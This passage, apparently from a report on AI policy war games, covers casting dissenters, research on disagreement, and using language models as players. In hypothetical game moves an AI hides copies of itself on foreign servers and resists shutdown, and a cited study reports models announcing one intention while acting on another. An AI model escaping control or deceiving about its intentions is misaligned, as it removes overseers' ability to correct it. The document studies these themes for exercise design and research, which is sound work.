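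Players can also challenge what the others take for granted. In the invented turn where all eight players assumed that the first company to build advanced AI wins for good, a ninth who expected the loser to catch up could have disputed the facilitator's 20 per cent odds. Whether this changed the game would depend partly on that player's role, since a sceptic playing the US president can refuse to race, but one playing the press can only publish criticism.

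Organisers could use the averaging formula directly in adjudication. Before a die roll, every player could privately write down the chance that an action succeeds, and the facilitator could roll against the average. If one player thought an AI had a 10 per cent chance of escaping a shutdown and another thought it had a 70 per cent chance, both estimates would count. No single person's worldview would set the odds, though the result could still be badly wrong.

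### A free hand for the opponent

Adversarial casting can mean letting the person who plays an opponent use any strategy to win, or it can mean including people who sincerely disagree about AI. These require different people, because a retired general may play an enemy very well without sharing its beliefs, while a sincere AI sceptic may not know how to play China.

The best-known warning about restricting an opponent is Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military exercise that cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people. Micah Zenko recounts it in *Millennium Challenge* (2015). Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, commanded Red, which played an adversary in the Persian Gulf. He expected Blue, the American side, to intercept his electronic communications, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier. He attacked first, with missiles and small boats, and sank more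 than a dozen American ships in the simulation, including an aircraft carrier.

The controllers restored the fleet and continued the exercise. They later ordered Red to switch on air-defence radars where Blue could destroy them, and stopped it from firing on aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. Van Riper gave up his command partway through. The military eventually acknowledged in its own report that the controllers had constrained Red to the point where a Blue victory was scripted.

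Restarting the game was defensible, because thousands of troops were waiting to take part in live exercises, and sending them home after Red's first attack would have wasted their training. But the rest of the game was then wrongly treated as a test of Blue's plans. The controllers kept stopping Red from acting, so the game couldn't show whether those plans would survive a capable opponent.

The same thing could easily happen in an AI exercise. Suppose the AI's player spends the first round hiding copies of the AI on foreign servers, and by the second round nobody can stop it. The facilitator may want to undo the move so that the other players can keep playing for the next three hours. That would be sensible in a training session. But if the organisers plan to publish lessons about containing AI, they should report that the AI won in the first round and treat the rest as a separate game with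 a weaker AI.

### Dissenters who mean it

When organisers cannot find a real sceptic, they can ask a player to argue the sceptic's case, a practice known as devil's advocacy. In *Effects of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry on decision making* (1990), Charles Schwenk combined earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions when someone criticised a proposed plan than when they received only an expert's recommendation. He found no clear advantage for dialectical inquiry, in which someone builds a rival plan from the opposite assumptions.

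However, a person who sincerely disagrees seems to do more good than an assigned critic. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared groups containing a real dissenter with groups containing one of three kinds of devil's advocate, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's own opinion. The real dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the three. One plausible reason is that people can dismiss an assigned critic's objections as part of the job, but find it harder to ignore a colleague who believes the plan will fail.

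*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared real disagreement with devil's advocacy among 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members already favoured the same option, while in others one member preferred a different one. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from seeking information that supported their preference over information that might count against it, partly because it made the groups less confident.

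Dissent can also help when the dissenters are wrong. Schulz-Hardt and several colleagues later gave 135 three-person groups a hidden profile, a problem they could solve only by pooling what each member knew. Groups that agreed on a wrong answer beforehand hardly ever found the right one, but groups that disagreed found it more often, even when every member had started with a wrong answer. This was largely because they discussed the problem more intensively. In the earlier example of the stolen AI model, a player who wrongly blamed a Russian spy might still have got the others to ask the lawyer who had recently left the company.

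These experiments used small groups with a defined problem, and none involved role-play. In an AI exercise, everyone plays a role. If the player running an AI company says that the rogue AI is probably an ordinary software fault, the others can't tell whether she believes it or thinks a chief executive would say it. They may treat a sincere objection as part of her role, and the benefit of inviting her could be lost. Organisers could let players briefly step out of their roles to say "I actually believe this", at least when the disagreement is about how AI works.

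### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute held an adversarial collaboration to test what happens when people who sincerely disagree about AI argue with each other (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). In this method, opponents work together to find out exactly where they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

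The institute recruited 11 sceptics, who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1 per cent in the persuasion tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the institute expected to put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10 per cent. It defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

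The two sides debated on an online forum for eight weeks. Every fortnight, each participant also had a one-to-one call with someone from the other side, and the two summarised each other's views. They then looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs about the longer-term danger. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The institute turned the 33 most promising into forecasting questions, spending about ten minutes on each and another hour or so on a few.

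| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant work, by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI severely harms humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
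| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Participants barely changed their views, and some of the changes had nothing to do with the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to growing government and public attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered theirs, not counting one who only corrected a typing error.

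In a survey at the end, each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so they were not simply misunderstanding each other. Most participants were satisfied with the people they had argued against, although three of the concerned group and one sceptic were not. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a deeper understanding might take longer, but the participants had already spent far more time on the question than players in any AI exercise could.

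The project did identify where the two groups disagreed. The sceptics thought it very likely that AI would surpass people at most work by 2100, but they disagreed with the concerned group about how soon AI would be far beyond humans in everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, which the sceptics thought a poor guide to the future.

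Even the best cruxes explained little of this disagreement. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5 per cent. Part of the reason is mathematical. A person's possible future estimates have to average out at today's, so someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever raising that estimate to 1 per cent.

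The cruxes could still help organisers write scenarios. Evidence of harmful power-seeking by AI, or of new lethal technologies, mattered most to the sceptics, while the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. The near-term economic effects of AI were a weak crux for both groups. So if an exercise is meant to show what would change people's minds, a test in which an AI resists shutdown would make a better second-turn event than a rise in unemployment.

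Academic opponents report somewhat more change in belief. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scholars who had worked with their critics reported that they or their adversary had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer. These are recollections by people who had agreed to cooperate with a rival, and many could run a new experiment to settle their disagreement, which nobody could do in 2023 for a question about 2100.

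Organisers would do better to record clearly what players disagree about than to hope that players will change one another's minds. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of podcast debates about AI risk, sorts the premises behind such disagreements into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. A facilitator could do the same during the debrief. Players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise meant different things by AGI, and an agreed definition could have removed that part of their disagreement, though no definition will settle whether the United States should risk a catastrophe to stay ahead of China.

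### Mixing parties and professions

Some organisers have tried to put opponents in the same game. The most detailed example comes from American politics. In May and June 2024, the journalist Barton Gellman and colleagues led five exercises on a second Trump presidency. *It is time to start war gaming for AGI* suggests these exercises as a model for AI. The Brennan Center's *The Democracy Futures Project* lists Republicans, Democrats and independents among the 175 players, along with union leaders, faith leaders and business executives.

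Gellman's *How to Harden Our Defenses Against an Authoritarian President* (Brennan Center, 2024) describes games with about 35 players in each six-hour session. The players were split into a Red team that included the president, a Blue team that resisted him and a Nonaligned team that included a judge. Republicans or former Republicans played every president and based their moves on Trump's public promises.

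In one game, the president tried to take command of the National Guard in all 50 states and use it against protesters. The Blue governor predictably resisted, but Gellman had not expected the Red governor, played by a retired Republican state legislator, to object too. The Red governor's reasons were practical. He might need the Guard for an emergency at home, and many of its members were police officers, firefighters and paramedics whose jobs would be left empty. A Democrat in that seat might have assumed that a Red governor would obey. One incident can't show that the player's background made the difference, but this is the kind of objection organisers hope a mixed group will produce.

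Players from different parties may still agree on the question at hand, since a Republican may oppose Trump's plans as strongly as any Democrat. Galen, in *America's Dark Future*, recalls that the organisers asked him to play "one of the ideological freaks" on the Red team. Someone who thinks of his character that way may play him as more extreme than a supporter would. Another participant, writing in The New Republic's *Here’s How President Trump Would Run Roughshod Over Our Democracy*, took the core lesson to be that people should do everything they could to elect Kamala Harris, although the organisers had described the exercises as nonpartisan. The Bulwark notes that former senior officials from Trump's first administration also took part, so some players knew how that administration worked, though they did not necessarily want its plans to succeed.

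The same problem arises in AI exercises when a safety researcher plays the head of an AI company. The researcher may know the industry well and still give the character motives that no real executive would recognise. A player who thinks the company is right to move fast could give reasons that a regulator in the game would have to answer.

RAND has concentrated on mixing players from different sectors. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) combines results from 26 games, played between April 2025 and May 2026, that used either RAND's Business and Civil Society scenario or an Economic Crisis scenario. The players came from government, business and civil society, and in nearly every game they warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers and overwhelm existing safety nets.

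Such wide agreement is more persuasive from players in three sectors than it would be from a group of labour economists. But both scenarios were about severe economic disruption, so the players were reacting to a danger the designers had already presented. It would have been more surprising and more informative if union leaders and chief executives had agreed on who should pay the displaced workers.

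Players from outside government should also bring different options. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) identify several that a National Security Council might never consider. Large customers could refuse to buy from AI developers without good safety practices, insurers could make those practices a condition of cover, and unions and employers could plan retraining for workers. The paper combines five tabletop exercises with interviews and published research, so these ideas may not have come from the players.

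The 2026 Ashby Workshops went further and invited faith communities and labour advocates, whom few AI exercises have included, alongside policymakers, technologists, business people and national security experts. Yet Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) describes "broad recognition among those shaping AI" that the time for merely admiring problems had passed. People who give up three days for an AI conference probably already agree that the subject is urgent, even if their backgrounds differ.

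### One mixed table or two like-minded ones

The Canadian exercise that CIGI hosted used breakout groups for part of the work. Any organiser with enough people for several tables has to decide whether to mix them at each table or seat like-minded people together.

Suppose 24 people are available, and half expect AI to transform the economy within three years while the others expect it to take thirty. At two mixed tables, each side would have to defend its assumptions, and specialists could correct one another's mistakes before the group acted on them. But each table would follow only one path. If the people playing the president at both tables expected rapid change, the organiser might never learn what those who expected slower change would have done.

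Splitting players into two groups by how fast they expect AI to progress would show how each belief affects their decisions. If both groups asked for a way to identify which AI had carried out an attack, the organiser could be fairly confident that the need did not depend on expected speed. If only one group wanted to nationalise the leading company, that would suggest that beliefs about speed affect the decision, though two games could differ by chance. The organiser should also allow for group polarisation, since discussion among like-minded players could leave the two groups further apart than when they arrived.

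RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise would suit this design because, as Smith and colleagues found, the response players wanted depended on whom they blamed for the attack. A mixed group may agree to wait for proof because its members suspect different culprits. Running the exercise with players who all already suspected China would show how quickly such a group might retaliate, which matters if a real president's advisers all suspected China too.

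An exercise may be able to get some of the benefits of both like-minded and mixed tables. RAND writes its second turn in advance, so players could spend the first turn at like-minded tables, then move to mixed ones, and every table could still receive the same update. The organiser would see what each camp recommends when nobody opposes it, and then how well those recommendations hold up when the other camp challenges them. This would be much harder in Intelligence Rising, where each table's actions create a different world.

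Leaving the mix to chance is risky when one side is small. If 10 per cent of a large pool are sceptics, a random table of twelve will have no sceptic 28 per cent of the time and only one 38 per cent of the time. A lone dissenter may not speak up. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people gave an obviously wrong answer about a third of the time when everyone else in the room had given it, but much less often when one other person answered correctly. Putting two sceptics at one table and none at another would probably be better than giving each table one.

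### What disagreement costs

A mixed group can spend much of its time arguing about whether the scenario could happen. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration distrusted arguments that depended on many theoretical steps, and an AI takeover scenario also depends on many such steps. If the facilitator forbids all objections, the sceptics have little reason to be there. As a compromise, the facilitator can ask each player before the game to write down the step they find least believable. The group can then play as if those steps had happened and discuss them in the debrief. Objections that affect the next decision, such as a claim that the AI could not control a factory without human help, still need an answer during play.

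Arguments can also turn hostile. The Forecasting Research Institute chose participants partly for being collaborative, but its moderators still had to step in a few times when forum discussion became combative. Those moderators had eight weeks to repair any damage, but a facilitator with a two-hour session may have to choose between cutting an argument short and losing a turn.

One faction may dominate even if both have the same number of players. Its members may be more senior, more willing to interrupt, or in the most powerful roles. If people worried about AI play the president and the head of the leading company, the sceptics can only comment on the decisions those players make. Organisers can reduce this imbalance by giving each faction at least one role that can block a major action. That helps to produce real negotiation, but it also makes deadlock more likely, and organisers shouldn't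 then report the deadlock as evidence that governments would be unable to agree.

Getting sceptics to attend at all may be the hardest problem. Someone who thinks superhuman AI is a fantasy has little reason to spend an afternoon role-playing its arrival. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had already taken part in the persuasion tournament, and the institute paid them by the hour. Several considered themselves worried about AI, and one told Rosenberg and colleagues that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". People who dismiss the subject are likely to be harder to recruit, and might raise objections that none of the 22 participants did.

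Paying sceptics would help persuade them to attend, as would giving them real influence on the game. An organiser could invite a sceptic to write one of the scenario's turns, perhaps one in which the dramatic AI breakthrough proves much less useful than its developer promised. The other players would then have to cope with a future they had not prepared for, and the sceptic would have a better reason to attend than being the person everyone else tries to convince.

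## Language models as stand-ins for people

An organiser who cannot get a sceptic or a Chinese official to attend can use a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, instead. In 2026 models played China in the game for members of Congress and Russia in the Arctic war game for NATO attachés. A model can be used on any date and in any role. A bigger advantage, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), is that planners can run many more simulations than they could with people alone. Hogan and Brennen's software took less than a minute to finish a short tabletop exercise about an AI accident that takes a small group twenty minutes or more.

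That would solve a recurring problem with human players. The comparison of officials and other professionals outlined earlier needs 84 teams, and an organiser could simulate that many in an afternoon. But the results would apply to officials only if the models played as officials do.

### How a model takes a seat

Hogan and Brennen's system, Snow Globe, is an early and fairly simple example. When a player has to act, the software sends a model a persona (a few lines describing the character), the history of the game so far, and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" The reply becomes the player's move. Players can have separate histories, so a secret attack appears only in the attacker's. For a team, the software collects an answer from each member and has a designated leader combine them, so the members never argue with one another.

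Another prompt turns the players' plans into a story of what happens next. Hogan and Brennen added the words "Include unexpected consequences," and the story then included events that no player had ordered. The adjudicating model sometimes also invented plans for the players, which is a more serious fault than a harsh ruling because it changes what a player did. A person can take over any seat, including the adjudicator's, through a web page that shows the prompt the model would have received. War Room (2026) describes some seminars at the US Army War College that kept people as the players and used models only to speed up adjudication.

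In the AI accident exercise, a single model played the whole management of a company whose chess-playing robot had fractured a seven-year-old opponent's finger. It proposed an apology, an investigation, a recall if the robot proved faulty, and better safety training. These steps were sensible, but real managers would probably have argued about how much blame to admit before their lawyers had seen the video.

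### 214 experts and three models

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, ran the same crisis with people and with language models. The people were 214 national security experts with backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government or universities. They played in 48 teams, each advising the US president during a confrontation near Taiwan between an American carrier group and many small Chinese militia boats. In the first move, the teams recommended when the ships could fire and how far to rely on a new AI-enabled weapon. The second move began after the president had used the weapon, regardless of the teams' advice, and it had killed or injured Chinese crew members by mistake. The teams then had to plan for China's response.

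Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, played the same game separately, with 80 simulated games for each set-up. In each game, the model wrote the whole discussion among six imaginary players and their decision. The researchers compared how often people and models chose each of 21 possible actions. They found no statistically significant difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. These counts may overstate how closely the models matched people, because a comparison with only 48 human teams can easily miss a moderate difference.

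People and models both responded to whether China was trying to escalate. But all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, and later to increase domestic defence production. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets. Human teams that made a de-escalatory choice in the first move made an aggressive one in the second 65 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for GPT-4o.

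The simulated discussions were poor because the imaginary players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to reach agreement through discussion. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony". Longer discussions led to more aggressive choices, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts, but also to more actions in total, which took all three models further away. An organiser could therefore change the result by changing the discussion length, a setting that has no equivalent in the crisis.

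The most important result for casting is that no choice changed significantly when the researchers varied the players' mix of age, gender and profession. They still found no significant difference when they described everyone on a team as a "strict pacifist" or everyone as an "aggressive sociopath". These models therefore could not have been used to learn whether a group of generals would decide differently from a group of diplomats.

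Hogan and Brennen noted that their result was different, since armed conflict became far more common when both leaders were hawks. The two studies differ in several ways, but one likely explanation is that Hogan and Brennen's personas contained goals, such as unifying a people even if that meant starting a war. Lamparth and colleagues described temperaments and kept the president's priorities the same for every team. A model may follow an instruction about what to achieve more readily than a description of who to be. Because no people played Hogan and Brennen's crisis, their result shows that a persona can change a model's play, but not that the change is realistic.

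### Tests with newer models

OpenAI has long since replaced the three models in that experiment. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six later models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, though these three also have newer successors. It compared the models with American MBA students in four simulations, about Greenland and the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and a wildfire. In each round, players chose one economic, one security and one political action for each country or organisation from menus of three to six options.

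In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students between 25 per cent (Grok) and 54 per cent (Gemini) of the time. In the second round, they did so between 16 and 33 per cent of the time, which is about what random choice from three to six options would give (17 to 33 per cent).

The set-up may account for much of that fall. The students heard and discussed the first round's results before choosing again, whereas the published prompt asks one model for every country's decisions in both rounds at once. It is also unclear how often two groups of students would have agreed with each other. The study has 63 first-round decisions for 22 countries and organisations, so there was only about one student group for each. If a second group had matched the first only half the time, 54 per cent would be excellent. Even a perfect match would only show that the models are good substitutes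 for MBA students, who may not decide as the people in charge would.

The choice of model matters as well. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne's study of models in simulated nuclear crises, found strong parallels with an earlier set of nearly 32,000 decisions. In that earlier set, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models cooperated even when it ruined them, and Anthropic's Claude adapted to its opponent. An organiser who uses whichever model the office already pays for is therefore also choosing how the player is likely to behave, perhaps without noticing.

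The language of the prompt can change a model's advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models whether a nuclear-armed country should attack a defenceless opponent. In contested cases, Claude Sonnet recommended a strike 93 per cent of the time in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. An English prompt that told the model to reason in Japanese lowered the figure to 37 per cent. Five other models recommended a strike in nearly every case, whatever the language. These were single questions rather than games, and no people answered them, so the results don't show which language makes a model a more realistic adviser. But an organiser casting a model as the Japanese prime minister would probably write the prompt in English without considering whether the language affects its answers.

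### Where the escalation comes from

Researchers have worried about escalation since at least 2024, when a study summarised by Stanford HAI found that five off-the-shelf models escalated simulated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) describes how models in simulated nuclear crises could announce one intention and act on another, and remembered when an opponent had shocked them. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the simulations. The human teams in the nuclear games described earlier seldom used them, though those games had different rules and crises.

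In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expected something similar when they put models in charge of two nuclear powers with an old border dispute. In the first version, the models set their own goals and avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, one side, Red, had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models avoided both war and demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red an explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear war followed.

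League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the objectives in a game rather than from the models' dispositions. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie offer the rival explanation that models learn from text in which threats and deterrence theory are far more common than accounts of backing down. League and Dawson ran each version of their game only a few times and say they cannot decide between the two explanations. Their game also let players write their own moves, while Payne's offered a menu, and this could instead explain why their result differed from his.

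Both explanations could be partly right, since an order to win may bring out whatever a model has learned about winning. People respond to objectives too, and Intelligence Rising's victory conditions may have encouraged its players to race. League and Dawson's experiment had no human teams playing all three versions. If people given Red's objective also used nuclear weapons, the brief would be at fault, and replacing the models with officials would not fix it.

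Language models that explain their choices in cooperative terms can still escalate. Solopova and colleagues found that their six models mostly gave stability and cooperation as reasons for their choices, with little adversarial reasoning, yet all six chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first.

### Role collapse and missing ideas

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that war games using language models should not inform planning, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, which is a documented argument that the system is safe for that use, backed by evidence others can check. In an open-ended game, a model's words can determine both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. Matlin does not think ordinary benchmarks can establish that this is safe. For now, Matlin would use such games to stress-test AI agents that might influence real decisions.

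The paper lists five ways these games can fail. Three of them, opaque adjudication, escalation through adjudication, and "decision laundering", mainly concern rulings and the use of results. Decision laundering would happen if, say, an official presented a strike he already favoured as a conclusion drawn from the game. The other two, role collapse and failure of strategic imagination, directly concern the choice of players.

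Lamparth and colleagues' pacifists and sociopaths made the same decisions when they should have been opposites, a clear case of role collapse. In an AI exercise, one model playing the president, the safety researcher and the Chinese premier might give them different vocabulary but the same estimate of how dangerous a new system is, and the transcript would look like agreement among three parties. Exercises about AI can also be awkward in a way that one about a Taiwan crisis is not, because the company that trained the model may be one of the characters.

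Strategic imagination fails when no player thinks of an option that a real government or company might use. Running the exercise more times helps only if the model has some chance of proposing that option. If it proposes nationalising an AI company in 1 per cent of runs, there is a 95 per cent chance that the proposal will appear at least once in 300 runs. If its training has made it practically unable to propose the idea, a million runs will not help, and readers could wrongly conclude from the number of runs that the organisers have covered every possibility.

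Matlin's demand for a safety case seems reasonable for anyone who wants to tell a government what happened in 1,000 simulated crises, even though human exercises inform policy without one. Intelligence Rising's lessons, for example, rest largely on three facilitators' impressions of games played mostly by people who had never made policy. But readers have a fair idea of what students know, and a facilitator can ask a student in the debrief why she did something. With models, the same hidden bias can repeat in every run. The part of the safety case on choosing players could include a sample of the same games played by people, and repeated runs with other models and reworded personas.

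### Grudges and forgetting

Some critics doubt that better models would solve the problem. In War on the Rocks (2026), Panda and Reddie say that treating games played entirely by models as war games is a "category error", because war games are meant for studying how people think. Such games can still be useful for studying the models.

In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) argues that human players arrive with grudges against the facilitator and preferences among the other players, and that they forget things in ways nobody understands well enough to program. A model's wide knowledge can even be a disadvantage, since no official in a crisis has that much information to hand. Cohen doubts that models will ever play a matrix game as a professional does, because they cannot reproduce "how weird people are".

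"Ever" may be too strong, because the technology is changing quickly and designers can already imitate some of these habits. Snow Globe's separate histories, for instance, would let an organiser delete half of what a simulated minister heard last week. But the organiser would have to guess which half a real minister would forget, and would then be studying the effects of that guess. Human players' odd behaviour doesn't exactly match that of the people they represent either. Some players of SIGNAL used nuclear weapons at random, which a president would be unlikely to do.

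The report on the Arctic game partly supports Cohen. George Mason University's National Security Institute found that the AI playing Russia in its game could behave too rationally, leaving out a leader's psychology and the pressures inside the regime. Such omissions also matter in an exercise on AI, where a chief executive might refuse to pause training because a former colleague runs the rival company.

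*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports a case in which models and people agreed. In the simulations, nuclear first use tended to come when a country was about to lose a conventional war, rather than when the state itself was collapsing. The author had reached similar conclusions through tabletop exercises with people. The agreement is encouraging, but one author's expectations may have influenced both the simulations and the exercises.

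### Rehearsals, minor seats and options

The case for using models is strongest where people will check the output. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), by a wargaming practitioner, recommends running a scenario thousands of times, with different starting conditions and dice rolls, before people play it. If a third of the rehearsals of an AI crisis end in the first turn because the president switches off the data centre, the organiser can fix the scenario before a former deputy secretary gives up an afternoon to play it. Rehearsals can also test more than one opening. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* warns that starting a game with China mobilised and the United States unprepared largely determines the result.

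Rehearsals with models will miss some faults. For example, a confusing rule that could delay a human team by twenty minutes might not affect a model. Designers also learn from how players respond to them and to the game, and an article in Defense One (2025) raises the question of what they learn when the player is a model.

Models can also fill minor seats, such as the press or an allied government that only has to answer a request. The facilitator can overrule an implausible reply with little harm to the exercise. Snow Globe can also give a human player AI advisers with different personas, which leaves the decision with the person. China is a major seat in an exercise about an AI race. According to Turn Zero, models can already play a "decent (not perfect)" opponent, which may be enough to give legislators practice. In research, however, every finding about how the United States should respond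 would depend on a model's portrayal of Beijing that nobody has compared with officials there. In a training exercise, a model cannot replace the trainee.

The third use is to collect options. An organiser could ask several companies' models how a government might respond to the theft of an AI model, remove the duplicates and give the list to people who know the law and the agencies involved. The players should write down their own ideas before they see the list, because a long and fluent one could easily stop them from looking further. The experts can then strike out whatever is illegal or too slow, and the organiser can see which of the remaining options nobody in the room had thought of.
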